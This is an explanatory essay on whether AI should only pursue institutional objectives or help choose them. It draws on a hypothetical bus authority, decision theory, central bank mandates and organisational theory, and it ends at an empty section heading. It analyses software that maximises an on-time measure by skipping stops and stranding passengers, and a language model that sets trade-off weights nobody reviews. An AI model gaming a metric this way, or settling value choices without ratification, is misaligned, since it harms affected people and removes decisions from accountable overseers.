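# Should AI help institutions choose their objectives, or only pursue the ones they are given?

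## What an institution's objectives are and what AI could do with them

Companies, public agencies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue their goals. A shop uses it to sell more, a benefits office to clear a backlog, and a transport agency to route its vehicles. Some institutions have also begun to consult AI when they decide what their goals should be. People disagree about whether AI should help with that decision or only pursue the goals that people choose.

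A city bus authority might try to get people to work, serve residents who have no car, and contain costs, and each month publish the share of its buses that ran on time. It could buy software that keeps the buses on time, which would leave its aims unchanged. It could also ask an AI system how much service the outlying districts should get when money is short, which is a question about the aims themselves.

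### Objectives

An objective, or goal, is a state of affairs that an institution tries to bring about or maintain. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define a goal in almost the same way, as a desired state of the world. For them, being in control means both setting goals and achieving them.

Decision analysis, the study of how to structure hard choices, sorts objectives by why they matter. A fundamental objective matters for its own sake in the decision at hand, while a means objective matters only because it serves a fundamental one. The bus authority's three aims are fundamental, but running on time is a means, because an empty bus that runs on time benefits nobody. Simon and Siebert explain in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* that Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who developed much of this vocabulary, recommends stating each objective with a verb, an object and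 a direction of preference. "Punctuality" then becomes "minimize the delay that passengers suffer", which makes it easier to ask how the delay harms them.

The words "in the decision at hand" matter because an end in one decision can be a means in another, as a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* points out. For the bus authority, getting people to work is an end. For a city council weighing buses against housing, it may be one of several ways to raise employment.

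Mixing the two kinds of objective also leads to double counting. JPT's *Asset Management* gives the example of an oil company with a pipeline. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and more hours of operation, and more hours of operation mean lower repair costs and higher revenue. A company that scores its options on both accidents and deaths counts the same deaths twice. The bus authority would make the same mistake if it gave a plan points for punctuality and more points for the workers who arrive on time because of it.

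Fundamental objectives can conflict, and sorting them does not resolve the conflict. Human Transit's *Basics*, an introduction to transit planning, gives the example of a town with 18 buses. If the planner puts them all on the busiest streets, waits are short and many people ride, but some districts have no service. If the planner spreads them over every street, everyone lives near a stop, but few people ride because buses rarely come. Both networks cost the same. Human Transit recommends choosing an explicit split, such as 60 percent of service for ridership and 40 percent for coverage, but says "there is no technical answer" to what the split should be. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker describes one board that made such a percentage split its policy in 2005. According to Human Transit, most agencies have never received clear direction on how to divide their service.

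### The on-time share, and how to raise it by skipping stops

A measure is a number people use to track an objective, and it may do so badly. Getting people to work is hard to measure, because it requires finding out where passengers are going and when they have to be there. Punctuality is easier, because the authority already knows where its buses are and needs only a rule for what "on time" means. Washington's transit agency counted a bus as on time if it came no more than two minutes early or seven minutes late, and aimed for 80 percent, according to a reader's complaint in The Washington Times (2019). The invented authority uses the same rule and target, and judges each trip by its arrival at the last stop.

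Suppose the authority runs 1,000 trips a day and 780 are on time, 20 short of its 80 percent target. One bus is running nine minutes late with eight stops left before the last. Each stop takes half a minute, so if the driver skips every other stop, the bus saves two minutes, arrives seven minutes late, and counts as on time. Three people were waiting at each of the four skipped stops, and the next bus is 15 minutes behind. Those 12 people lose 180 minutes in total, while the 30 other passengers save at most two minutes each, or 60 in total. If drivers do this on 20 late trips a day, the authority reaches its target, but the monthly figure doesn't include the 240 people a day left waiting at skipped stops.

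Skipping a stop can be a good idea. If the next bus is two minutes behind instead of 15, the 12 people lose only 24 minutes in total, and the passengers as a group may save time. San Francisco's transit agency gives this reason in *Why Muni Sometimes Doesn't Stop* to explain why its controllers often order drivers to pass stops when vehicles have bunched together. The problem with the on-time share is that it rises by the same amount whether the next bus is two minutes behind or 15.

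Real transit agencies do skip stops to recover time. In Portland, TriMet tells riders in *The bus train drove past me without stopping* that a bus marked "Drop Off Only" may be so late that it has stopped picking people up. In Melbourne, the rail operator's contract called for more than 88 percent of trains to be on time. Star Weekly's *Sydenham line* reported late trains running past crowded stations and speculation that the operator was trying to avoid a penalty. The operator told Bayside News that it ran trains express only to recover from a major disruption or prevent one. The reports do not establish its motive. In *Labor Government Moves To Curb Station Skipping* (2015), the Victorian Government responded by adding a second measure, the published number of unplanned express runs. The first month's report listed 97 out of more than 60,000 services.

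LA Metro's *Review of Metro Bus Pass-Ups* (2025), an inspector general's study of buses that leave waiting passengers behind, found that most agencies treat on-time performance as their most important measure of reliability. It could identify only one agency that actively tracks the passengers left behind. In Los Angeles, pass-ups accounted for a quarter of all recorded customer comments in one year (5,186 of 20,643). The study attributes most pass-ups to full buses and drivers who could not see the passenger, so it isn't evidence that drivers skipped stops to stay on schedule. In Atlanta, MARTA's *Bus Missed Trip Rate* counts a trip as missed only when the bus serves no stops, so a bus that served one stop and passed the rest would not be counted. Scholars call it goal displacement when a measure or rule replaces the aim it was meant to serve.

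### What software needs before it can pursue a goal

An optimizing system is software that searches through possible plans for the one with the highest or lowest score. Somebody has to supply the formula for the score, which is called the objective function. The crudest one for the bus authority would be on-time trips divided by all trips. If a system maximizes this number and is allowed to tell drivers where to stop, it can end up telling them to skip stops without anyone suggesting it, because the formula doesn't count the people waiting there.

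Transport researchers write better ones. *A Robust Integrated Multi-Strategy Bus Control System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier model for deciding which stops to skip, which minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$F = aW + bV + cC$$

Here *W* is the passengers' total waiting time, *V* their total time in the vehicle, and *C* the operating cost. The 12 people at the kerb now count, through *W*. But the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which fix how much money the authority will spend to save a passenger a minute of waiting, have to come from somewhere other than the search for the best plan, which takes them as given. And whatever the weights are, a woman without a car, on a street with no bus, adds nothing to *F*, because she neither waits nor rides.

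One way to protect her is a constraint, a limit that a plan must respect however well it scores otherwise. The authority might require a stop within some fixed distance of every home. *Application of Modular Vehicle Technology to Mitigate Bus Bunching* (2022) applies constraints to a simple rule for skipping stops. A bus skips its next stop when the gap between it and the bus ahead is more than a chosen multiple of the scheduled gap. With a scheduled gap of ten minutes and a multiple of 1.5, a bus that leaves a stop 16 minutes after the one ahead would skip the next stop. The constraints are that no bus may skip two stops in a row, so that passengers who miss their stop do not have far to walk back, and that no two buses in a row may skip the same stop, so that nobody waits too long.

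Whether to treat something as a constraint or an objective is itself a decision. If "contain costs" means a budget ceiling, the software may spend up to the ceiling, and spending less doesn't count as an improvement. If it means that lower costs are always better, the software will keep cutting service to save money as long as the savings outweigh the lost service under its assigned weights.

A language model is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out requests. Language models are the best-known form of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Unlike an optimizing system, which cannot start without a formula, a language model will accept a request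 such as "improve the bus service", and its answer will depend on how it interprets "improve". It can also write an objective function and pass it to an optimizing system, so a single request can use both.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people intend, and it can fail at more than one point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) separates specification, which defines a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Software that skips stops to maximize the on-time share would pass verification, because it follows its formula exactly and the mistake is in the specification.

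### Executor, adviser, setter

AI could play three roles in relation to the authority's goals. As an executor, it pursues a goal that people have already set. For example, the authority decides that buses should come at even intervals, and software tells drivers when to wait at a stop to maintain them. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) reports a pilot of such a tool on a crowded route with 47 stops. The tool held buses at only two stops, both early in the route. Compared with a baseline period, the average wait fell by 0.3 minutes per rider, or 5.7 percent, and the reduction lasted to the end of the line.

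As an adviser, AI can help people decide on a goal in several ways. It may only ask questions and report the answers, which decision analysts call elicitation. A language model could interview board members and passengers about what they want from the buses, for instance whether they would walk ten minutes to a bus that comes every ten minutes. It may also propose objectives that nobody had mentioned, such as getting night-shift workers home safely. Simon and Siebert tried out this use when they had chatbots draft sets of objectives for organizations and policymakers, on subjects from the evacuation of large buildings to military energy supply. Or it may compare the options and recommend one, for example by advising the board to adopt the 60–40 split and giving its reasons. A system that only asks can still influence the answer through its choice of questions, but one that recommends argues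 for a particular goal.

As a setter, AI chooses the goal. The board might pass a resolution that lets a system reset the split between busy streets and outlying districts every quarter and requires planners to follow it. AI can also set the goal without a resolution. If a planner asks a language model to improve the timetable, the model fills in *a*, *b* and *c*, and nobody looks at the weights before the new timetable takes effect, then the model has set the value of a minute of waiting.

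Whether an AI advises on an institution's objectives or sets them depends partly on what people do with its output. Formally, the AI is an adviser if its proposed goals need ratification, meaning approval by the people with authority to adopt them. But if a board ratifies every recommendation without reading it, the AI sets the objectives in practice.

AI already plays all three roles to some degree, and a few governments and companies have even given AI systems seats in cabinets and on boards.

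### Why an institution is not a person

A person can accept or reject a goal that an AI system suggests and change course the same day. The bus authority can't move that quickly, because no one person sets its goals. Chin and colleagues treat a company or a government as an entity made up of smaller entities, each with its own goals, and observe that such bodies set goals through negotiation and communication. In their example, a delivery company sets the routes, but its drivers have their own aims, and parcels arrive on time only if the two sets of aims fit together well enough. The bus authority has drivers too, along with planners, a finance director, a board and passengers, and they have not all agreed on what it should aim for.

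The authority also has a mandate, the task that a higher body gave it. Suppose the city council founded it to provide public transport throughout the city. The board may then shift service between districts, but it may not give up buses for property development, however good the returns. A company's mandate comes from its charter and owners, and a ministry's comes from legislation.

Within the mandate, each office has limited powers. The head of planning can move a stop. The finance director can refuse to pay for a new route, but only the board can decide, by a vote, that the outlying districts no longer matter. An AI system trying to learn what "the authority" wants must therefore ask particular people, and the finance director and a cleaner who rides the first bus of the morning will give it different answers. Alignment with an institution has the added difficulty that a system can faithfully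 follow one official's intentions and still pursue a goal that the official had no power to set.

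## The arguments for and against confining AI to given goals

An institution could try to keep control of its goals with a rule that AI may only be an executor. People would settle the goals by their usual procedures, and the system would start work when they had finished. The argument for restriction, which supports such a rule, has four premises, in which an "end" is a fundamental objective:

1. Choosing ends takes value judgements that expertise cannot settle.
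2. Only people who have authority over the institution, and who answer for it, may make those judgements.
3. These people can state the ends well enough before the work starts.
4. A system that works to stated ends leaves them unchanged.

Premise 1 would be false if disputes about ends disappeared whenever the parties agreed on the facts. If the members of the bus authority's board accepted the same forecasts and then always agreed on how to split service between busy streets and outlying districts, they would have no value judgement left to make. Premise 2 is a claim about legitimacy, so no experiment can refute it. The closest counterevidence would be an institution that the people it affects accept even though its goals come from somebody who answers to no one. Premise 3 fails if boards that state their goals carefully keep finding, when they see the results, that they left out something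 they had always cared about. Premise 4 fails if institutions that adopt a tool end up with different goals without anyone deciding to change them.

Suppose all four premises are true. The first two are enough to rule out AI as a setter, because a setter makes the value judgements itself. They don't rule out an adviser, because a board that hears a recommendation, thinks about it and votes has still made the judgement. Ruling out advisers also requires premises 3 and 4. If people can state their ends without help, and those ends stay the same while the system works, then advice about ends risks undue influence and has little benefit.

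The argument for participation has three premises:

- (a) People state their objectives badly.
- (b) AI can help them do better.
- (c) The help need not shift their values or take over their authority.

Premise (a) would be false if decision makers working alone listed nearly all the objectives they would recognize as their own on a fuller list. A trial could refute (b) by comparing groups that use AI with groups that get a checklist, a human facilitator or just another hour to think. Premise (c) is harder to refute, because a single way of helping that leaves values and authority where they were would prove it. That also limits its use to an institution, which needs to know about the particular system it is about to buy. It would be a bad sign if, in an experiment, advisers with opposite leanings led similar people to opposite goals, or if a board had stopped rejecting recommendations. A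 change of mind alone would not be, because a board member who drops a goal on learning that it will cost three times as much may have the same values as before.

Good advice can also threaten (c). Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) carries the abstract of an essay by Thomas A. Smith, a law professor, about machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision maker's own judgement. Smith accepts that deferring to such advice is often rational. But people who defer throughout a career, in institutions that require reasons only for departing from a recommendation, may lose the capacities that human control depends on, even if each decision to defer was sound. This could happen on the bus authority's board if a member had to write a memo to reject the system's proposed split but could accept it by raising a hand.

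The two arguments conflict most directly over how well people can state their objectives, since (a) comes close to denying premise 3. Both could also fail, because people may state their objectives badly and AI may not help. An institution would then have no good reason to use AI as an adviser, and an AI confined to execution would pursue badly stated objectives.

### Where the division between ends and means comes from

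The best-known statement of this division is in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. People can use reason to discover facts and work out what follows from them, but in Hume's view neither moves anyone to act unless they already want something. He concluded that reason is, and ought to be, the "slave of the passions". He did allow that information can change what a person pursues, because a desire may rest on a mistake. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it isn't.

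The German sociologist Max Weber applied a similar division to public life, and his work contains both premises 1 and 2. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, he argued that people can use science to learn whether their chosen means will work, what else those means will bring about, and whether their aims are consistent with each other, but not to learn what they ought to want. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he added that a good civil servant carries out an order he disagrees with as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, while a political leader is personally responsible for what he decides.

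Herbert Simon, the American political scientist and economist, turned this into a theory of organizations in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He wrote that every decision rests on factual premises, which observation can test, and value premises, which it can't. For example, "Cutting this route would save $400,000 a year" is a factual premise, while "The saving matters more than the 90 people who ride it" is a value premise. Simon thought that experts had no special qualification to judge value premises, and that democratic institutions exist largely to settle them.

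He also saw that the division is hard to apply. Most goals that an official receives are means to something further, so they mix facts and values. And people often state their ends incompletely because they haven't considered what else they could achieve by acting differently. This second point is an objection to premise 3, though he also supplied much of the vocabulary for premise 1.

In his 1960s essay *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways experts and politicians can share the work. In the decisionist model, which he associated with Weber, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. In the technocratic model, experts work out what the situation requires and politicians have little left to do except approve it. In the pragmatic model, which he took from John Dewey, politicians tell experts what is needed, experts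 tell politicians what is possible, and each side revises its view in response.

If AI takes the expert's place, it roughly executes goals in the decisionist model, sets them in the technocratic model and advises on them in the pragmatic model. Habermas preferred the pragmatic model. He thought technocrats wrongly treated questions about how people should live as technical problems, and mistook the interests behind a technology for necessity. He also thought decisionists wrongly put the choice of goals beyond rational discussion, because what people value depends partly on what they believe they can have. For example, a bus board may have given up on outlying districts because a full-sized bus there runs nearly empty. If it learns that shared vans could serve them at a third of the cost, it may start to want a service it had stopped considering. Habermas also required the public to take part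 in this exchange, so a board that discussed its goals only with its software would not meet his standard.

### Mudd's objection

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) applies the older division to AI, describing AI systems as tools that carry out purposes supplied from outside and holding the organizations that buy and deploy them responsible for the results. The point about responsibility supports premise 2. But the description of current systems is incomplete, because a language model given a vague request has to supply part of the purpose itself.

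In an essay published by Aeon in October 2026, the philosopher Sasha Mudd questions the division between choosing goals and pursuing them. According to *Boards ask how a model performs* (Neely, 2026), Mudd traces much of the AI field back to Hume's picture of reason as a servant, in which a system is intelligent if it is good at reaching goals that come from elsewhere. Mudd contrasts this with Kant's view that reason must also judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. Defining intelligence as optimization leaves that judgment to whoever controls the objective function. Mudd writes that "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture," and goals such as speed, growth and engagement become defaults without debate.

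Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, extends the argument to business. A team picks a metric because it is easy to measure, or a vendor ships a product with a built-in objective. The pilot does well by that measure, and 18 months later nobody can say who decided the system should pursue it. Neely recommends that executives be able to name, for every important system, its objective, the person who chose it, the trade-offs they accepted and the date of the next review.

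Neely's scenario is hypothetical, but it shows a gap in the argument for restriction. Premise 3 is about whether people *can* state their ends. An institution may be able to state its ends but never do so, and a rule that AI must pursue only the goals it is given does not help when nobody has given it any.

Mudd's essay does not support the case for participation either. In a commentary that shares the essay's title, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, Downes (2026) quotes Mudd's fear that people used to being "predicted, nudged, ranked and served" will lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their allegiance. An AI adviser that is always ready with a list of goals could make this worse. Downes disagrees with Mudd and adds that the essay leaves out Hume's belief in a moral sense. This matters because a Humean with a moral sense can object to a goal as well as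 serve it. Kant's view is also consistent with premise 1, because Kant thought that examining ends takes reason, which every adult has, not expert knowledge.

### Hard choices

The account of hard choices by Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, offers a more precise defence of premise 1. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains the account and applies it to AI. A choice is hard in Chang's sense when each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that the options in such a case may be "on a par", which differs from the two explanations people usually assume, that they lack information or that the options are equally good.

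The argument relies on a small improvement. Suppose the bus authority can afford either of two networks. Network *A* concentrates on busy streets, carries 50,000 riders a day and puts 60 percent of residents near a stop. Network *B* spreads out, carries 38,000 and reaches 90 percent. The board studies both and cannot call either one better. Then an engineer retimes some traffic signals, which turns *A* into *A*⁺, the same network with 50,500 riders. *A*⁺ is better than *A*, so if *A* and *B* were equal in value, *A*⁺ would also be better than *B*. But the board may be just as undecided between *A*⁺ and *B* as it was before. In that case *A* and *B* were not equal, and since neither was better, they must stand in some fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

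No objective function can represent this relation, because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or unequal. If it scores *A* and *B* the same, it must rank the improved network above *B*:

$$u(A^+) > u(A) = u(B)$$

If an AI gives different scores to options that are on a par, it ranks one above the other when neither is better. Chang thinks this forced ranking distorts people's values, and said in a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), that acting on it at scale becomes misalignment. In a New Statesman column (2021), Chang extended the point to governments, many of whose policy choices are between options on a par. In Chang's account, people settle a hard choice by committing to one option, which creates a reason for it that did not exist before.

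Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not. The argument for "cannot" is that every application of machine learning needs a formula that reduces good and bad to a single number. Developers do train language models with such formulas, but the formulas score the model's text and do not rank bus networks. A language model can explain why neither network is better, and it can also pick one and stick to it. The best reason for "should not" is that the commitment would be the model's and not the board's. This repeats premise 2, and parity explains only why somebody has to commit, not who should.

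Chang proposes that AI recognize hard choices and hand them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project Chang leads, with British government funding, to redesign AI systems for such decisions. Such a system would do more than pursue the goals it was given, since it would also alert the board to a choice it had to make about its objectives.

It may be difficult to build. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents that rely on multi-objective optimization, a search for plans that do well on several objectives at once, are structurally unable to recognize options that have no common measure. The two bus networks suggest why. Going from *B* to *A* gains 12,000 riders and loses 30 percentage points of coverage, so the networks tie if a point of coverage is worth 400 riders. Software can calculate and report that figure, but it is the same whether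 the board has a rate of exchange it hasn't yet thought through or has none. Wang also considers putting a person in the loop insufficient in many settings.

Chang's account is more difficult to apply to institutions than to individuals. To show that ignorance is not what makes a choice hard, Chang describes a person choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet who has tasted both and is the only authority on which tastes better. A board is never in that position. It doesn't know what will happen to people who lose their bus, so its indecision may come from ordinary ignorance. The board may also be split, with half the members firmly for *A* and half firmly for *B*, in which case no individual faces a hard choice. Chang's account therefore shows that some choices of ends may have no uniquely right answer, but not how many of an institution's disputes are like that.

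Goodman notes in a footnote that a question with no right answer can still have wrong ones, such as a hiring system that is "fair" because it gives all the jobs to men. Expertise can rule out options in less obvious cases too. Suppose an employer scores applicants by their chance of doing the job well, and wants three things: scores that are accurate on average for each sex, the same average score for good male and good female candidates, and the same average score for poor ones. Goodman cites a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on conditions like these. No scoring system can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups contain the same share of good candidates. For example, if 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do well, and the system has no information except sex, accurate scores are 60 percent for every man and 40 percent for every woman. A good female candidate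 then scores 20 points less than an equally good male one. The theorem shows that the employer's goal is impossible, but not which condition to give up.

Weber's consistency check works in a similar way. Suppose that in March the bus board keeps a route that brings one percent of residents within reach of a stop, although the same buses would attract 500 more riders elsewhere. In June it scraps a similar route to gain 100 riders. The first vote makes sense only if one percentage point of coverage is worth at least 500 riders, and the second only if it is worth no more than 100. A program could find this conflict in the minutes, but it could not determine which vote was mistaken, and the board might answer that the two districts differ in a way the program didn't count.

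In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) take a similar position on disputes about whether an AI system is safe. They argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve the vagueness in those disputes, and that people must also deliberate about the politics of the system's development and the setting in which it is used. This leaves formalism a partial role. Premise 1 is likewise right that expertise cannot settle the choice of ends by itself, but expertise can still contribute a good deal, so the premise does not support a ban on AI advisers.

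### Central banks

Many central banks divide authority much as the argument for restriction would, with economists in the AI's place. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer introduced the usual terms for this division in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). A bank has goal independence if it chooses its own aims, and instrument independence if it chooses the means, chiefly the interest rate. They recommended instrument independence without goal independence. A government that controls interest rates may cut them before an election, which raises employment at once and inflation later. But how much inflation a country should accept is a political question, and voters can't remove a central banker who answers it badly.

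The Bank of England follows this recommendation closely. The Bank of England Act 1998 gives it the objective of price stability and, subject to that, of supporting the government's economic policy. The Treasury defines price stability and must restate the definition at least once a year. Its first target was 2.5 percent inflation on a retail prices index, which it changed in December 2003 to 2 percent on the consumer prices index. A committee of the Bank sets the interest rate. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor, who heads the Treasury, explaining the miss and what the Bank will do about it. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can take back control of interest rates.

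In the United States, Congress gave the Federal Reserve a vaguer task. Since 1977 the law has required it to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but has set no number for any of them. The Fed has since defined its inflation goal itself, without a vote in Congress. In January 2012 its policy committee announced that 2 percent inflation, measured by a price index it chose, was most consistent with this mandate. It declined to set a number for employment, because maximum employment changes for reasons outside monetary policy and cannot be measured directly. In 2020 it decided to aim for somewhat more than 2 percent after long periods of low inflation, so that inflation would average 2 percent over time, and in 2025 it dropped that policy.

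Congress therefore gave the Fed a goal, and the Fed decided part of what that goal meant, much as a language model does with a vague request. But the president nominates the Fed's governors, the Senate confirms them, and the chair testifies before Congress twice a year. If Congress dislikes the number, it can summon the people who chose it or change the law.

Three features make the division workable in Britain. The target is narrow, so the Bank doesn't have to weigh inflation against housing or defence. It is measurable, and the national statistics office, which doesn't set interest rates, publishes the figure every month. And it can be revised by a known procedure, without a crisis. The Bank still has to make some value judgements. When inflation is too high, the committee must decide how quickly to bring it down, and doing so faster usually means losing more jobs. In 2013 the Treasury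 responded by asking the committee to explain the trade-offs it was making, but left the choice to the committee.

A narrow goal can also leave out serious risks. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, British inflation stayed mostly close to the Bank of England's target while the banks became dangerously fragile, a risk the target did not cover. In 2012 Parliament passed a law that set up a second committee at the Bank, with financial stability as its objective. Elected politicians had set the Bank's objectives throughout, but they needed to notice that one was missing and add it.

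Canada's central bank helps choose its own goal. The Bank of Canada and the government renew the inflation target by joint agreement, normally every five years, after the bank has researched the alternatives. Before the 2021 renewal, the bank compared several possible targets, including one for average inflation and one that gave employment equal weight with inflation, and consulted the public. The two sides kept the 2 percent target and published their agreement. This arrangement is close to Habermas's pragmatic model, and it shows that experts can advise on the goal they will pursue while elected ministers keep the power to refuse.

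The bus authority could easily copy the annual review and the open letter, but a suitable target would be harder to find. The share of buses that run on time is as narrow and measurable as an inflation rate, yet the authority could reach 80 percent every month by leaving passengers behind at stops.

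## Whether goals can be stated in full before they are pursued

Britain's inflation target is about as clear as an institution's goal can be, and it still left out the stability of the banks. Premise 3 of the argument for restriction allows some omissions, because it requires people to state their ends well enough, not completely, before the work starts. The bus authority doesn't have to list everything it cares about, as long as someone notices and corrects an omission before the software does serious harm.

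The premise fits a standard picture of planning. Banfield's *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959) describes an actor, either a person or an organization, that has ends and selects a course of action to attain them. Optimizing software also needs an objective before it can look for ways to achieve it. But several scholars who studied how organizations decide concluded that institutions often work in a different order, and sometimes have good reasons to.

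### Ends that people discover while choosing means

Herbert Simon, whose division between factual and value premises supports premise 1, argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that a course of action has to satisfy a whole set of requirements. People call one of them the goal, largely for convenience, but in Simon's view the goal is the whole set. Suppose the bus authority's planners find a timetable that costs $20 million, carries 40,000 riders a day and puts 90 percent of residents near a stop. They could describe it as the cheapest timetable that meets their minimums for ridership and coverage, or as the one that carries the most riders within their budget and coverage minimum. Both descriptions can be true of the same timetable, so there is no point in asking whether the authority's real goal is low cost or high ridership.

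Simon had already built this idea into satisficing, his term for searching until an option is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Later researchers mostly took "good enough" to mean a target level on a single scale. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, point out that Simon meant several separate requirements and assumed that doing better on one can't make up for failing another.

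If Simon was right, people who want to give software "the goal" must give it every requirement, including those nobody has written down because nobody has proposed breaking them. For example, the authority may have no rule against scheduling a driver for seven hours without a toilet break, because no human planner would do it.

Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, made a stronger claim in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). According to the University of Utah teaching page *"Muddling Through"?*, he proposed choosing values and policies together, comparing a few options and leaving out much that matters. Textbooks told administrators to clarify their values first and then find the policy that served them best. Under Lindblom's method, the usual test of a good policy is that people agree on it, even if they don't agree on what it is for.

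Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, gives the example of a man buying a car. He compares particular cars, without first working out how much speed, status and beauty are worth to him and then looking for the right mixture. He may not think about beauty at all until he starts looking. Most policy analysts similarly find it very hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have specific policies in front of them. Lindblom's decision maker therefore expects to learn what he values from the choices he makes, and thinks that in the long run policies shape objectives as much as the reverse.

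A bus board might say that ridership and coverage matter equally. Then a planner proposes moving the 10 p.m. hospital bus to the morning rush, where it would carry four times as many people, and every member objects. The members already had a view about night workers, but no earlier question had prompted them to state it.

The organization theorist James March observes in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978) that a rational chooser has to guess both what an action will lead to and what he will want when it does. Forecasting software can help with the first guess, but a board that orders buses with a 12-year life is also guessing what later boards and passengers will care about. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) traces through March's career the concern that even models that allow for people's limited knowledge fall short, partly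 because goals are unstable and inconsistent. In *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971), March suggested that organizations treat their goals as hypotheses and sometimes act before they have a good reason, to find out what they value. A New York University class handout on the essay, also titled *The Technology of Foolishness*, lists "the preexistence of purpose" first among the articles of faith that March thought society holds.

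According to the reading notes *Designing the Evolving Artifact*, Simon held in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that the idea of final goals doesn't fit with people's limited ability to foresee the future. He therefore advised planners to leave their successors as many alternatives as possible and to avoid irreversible commitments. The bus authority could follow this advice by leasing vans for the outlying districts for a year before it sells the large buses.

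These accounts weaken premise 3 but don't refute it. They rest mostly on observation and argument, and Lindblom wrote that he would like to see research document his description of how governments budget. An institution that discovers its goals by acting can also excuse any result. If ridership collapses, the board can say it has learned how much it cares about coverage, and the city council will have no earlier statement of its goals to hold it to.

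The difficulty also depends on the kind of decision. Lindblom quotes Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, who thought that a simple explicit model could capture most of what matters in controlling traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision. Keeping the buses at even intervals is more like the traffic problem. The authority can state that goal in advance, give it to software and probably not regret it, but it can't do the same with a goal like "serve the city well".

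### Agreements that depend on leaving things unsaid

People may also have reasons for not stating their goals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. They may all want to protect an endangered species, for example, though one thinks humans have duties to nature, another wants a stable ecosystem and a third hopes for new medicines. If they had to agree on the reason first, they might never protect the species.

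Lindblom had made a similar point about legislators, who can vote for the same tax bill for different reasons. One wants lower taxes for their own sake, and another wants them as a means to full employment. He thought that forcing them to agree on whether lower taxes were an end or a means would be impossible in practice and dangerous for political stability.

Suppose the seven members of the bus board vote unanimously to keep a night bus. Three want hospital staff to get home safely, two want customers for the restaurants, and two promised the bus to their district. Then the authority buys scheduling software, and the vendor asks how much a night passenger is worth compared with a daytime one. Each member would give a different number. By settling on one, they will also decide questions they left open when they voted, such as whether the bus should go past the hospital or the restaurants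 when it can't do both.

In *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (Science, 2020), the economist Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller argued that users have to specify the quantity a machine-learning system optimizes. Policymakers who must explain such a system will therefore have to be more explicit about their objectives, and will expose trade-offs they had left implicit. Coyle and Weller thought this might require a public debate about how much weight each objective should get.

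Their argument can be read as good news for the people who lose by a trade-off, because explicit weights give them something to contest. When a board leaves the trade-off open, a vendor's default settings may decide it, and those people don't know whom to ask. Economists had long asked governments for this kind of clarity. Lindblom's list of their recommendations, drawn from Arthur Smithies's study of the federal budget, begins with defining objectives as clearly as possible.

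The argument can also be read as a warning that the board could lose a night bus all seven members want because they can't agree on a number they didn't need in order to vote for it. Lindblom suspected that the economists had based their recommendations on an idea of how one person solves a small problem, and that nobody had shown those recommendations improved government decisions.

The damage done by making goals explicit depends on what the software requires. It doesn't need a weight for night passengers if the board gives it a constraint instead, such as at least one bus an hour until 1 a.m. The members can keep their compromise because they can agree on that constraint for seven different reasons.

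The constraint still means giving up some service elsewhere, and optimizing software can usually calculate how much. Suppose the night bus carries 25 people, and dropping it would free enough driver time to carry 200 more daytime riders. By keeping it, the board values each night rider at least as highly as eight daytime riders. The board can publish that figure without agreeing on why the night bus is worth keeping. Residents then know what the compromise gives up, which answers much of the complaint about hidden trade-offs.

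Managers have a different reason to keep the list of goals short. Michael Jensen argued that a manager told to maximize several things at once has no way to make a reasoned decision, while Marshall Meyer found that firms commonly have 50 to 60 top-level measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal started from this disagreement and simulated organizations whose members pursued many weakly correlated goals. Performance stopped improving because the members could not find changes that improved everything, so they stayed with what they had. As a rough illustration, if a change has an even chance of improving each of ten unrelated measures, only about one change in a thousand will improve all ten.

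The simulated organizations did better across the full set of goals when managers gave people only some of those goals. Managers could focus everyone on one goal, give each department a different one, or pursue one goal at a time and change it periodically. But the simulated decision makers could not weigh one goal against another, whereas software can easily weigh 60 measures once somebody has supplied the weights. The result is therefore a reason to give staff a short list, but applying it to an optimizing system would be risky.

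### What happens when software pursues part of a goal

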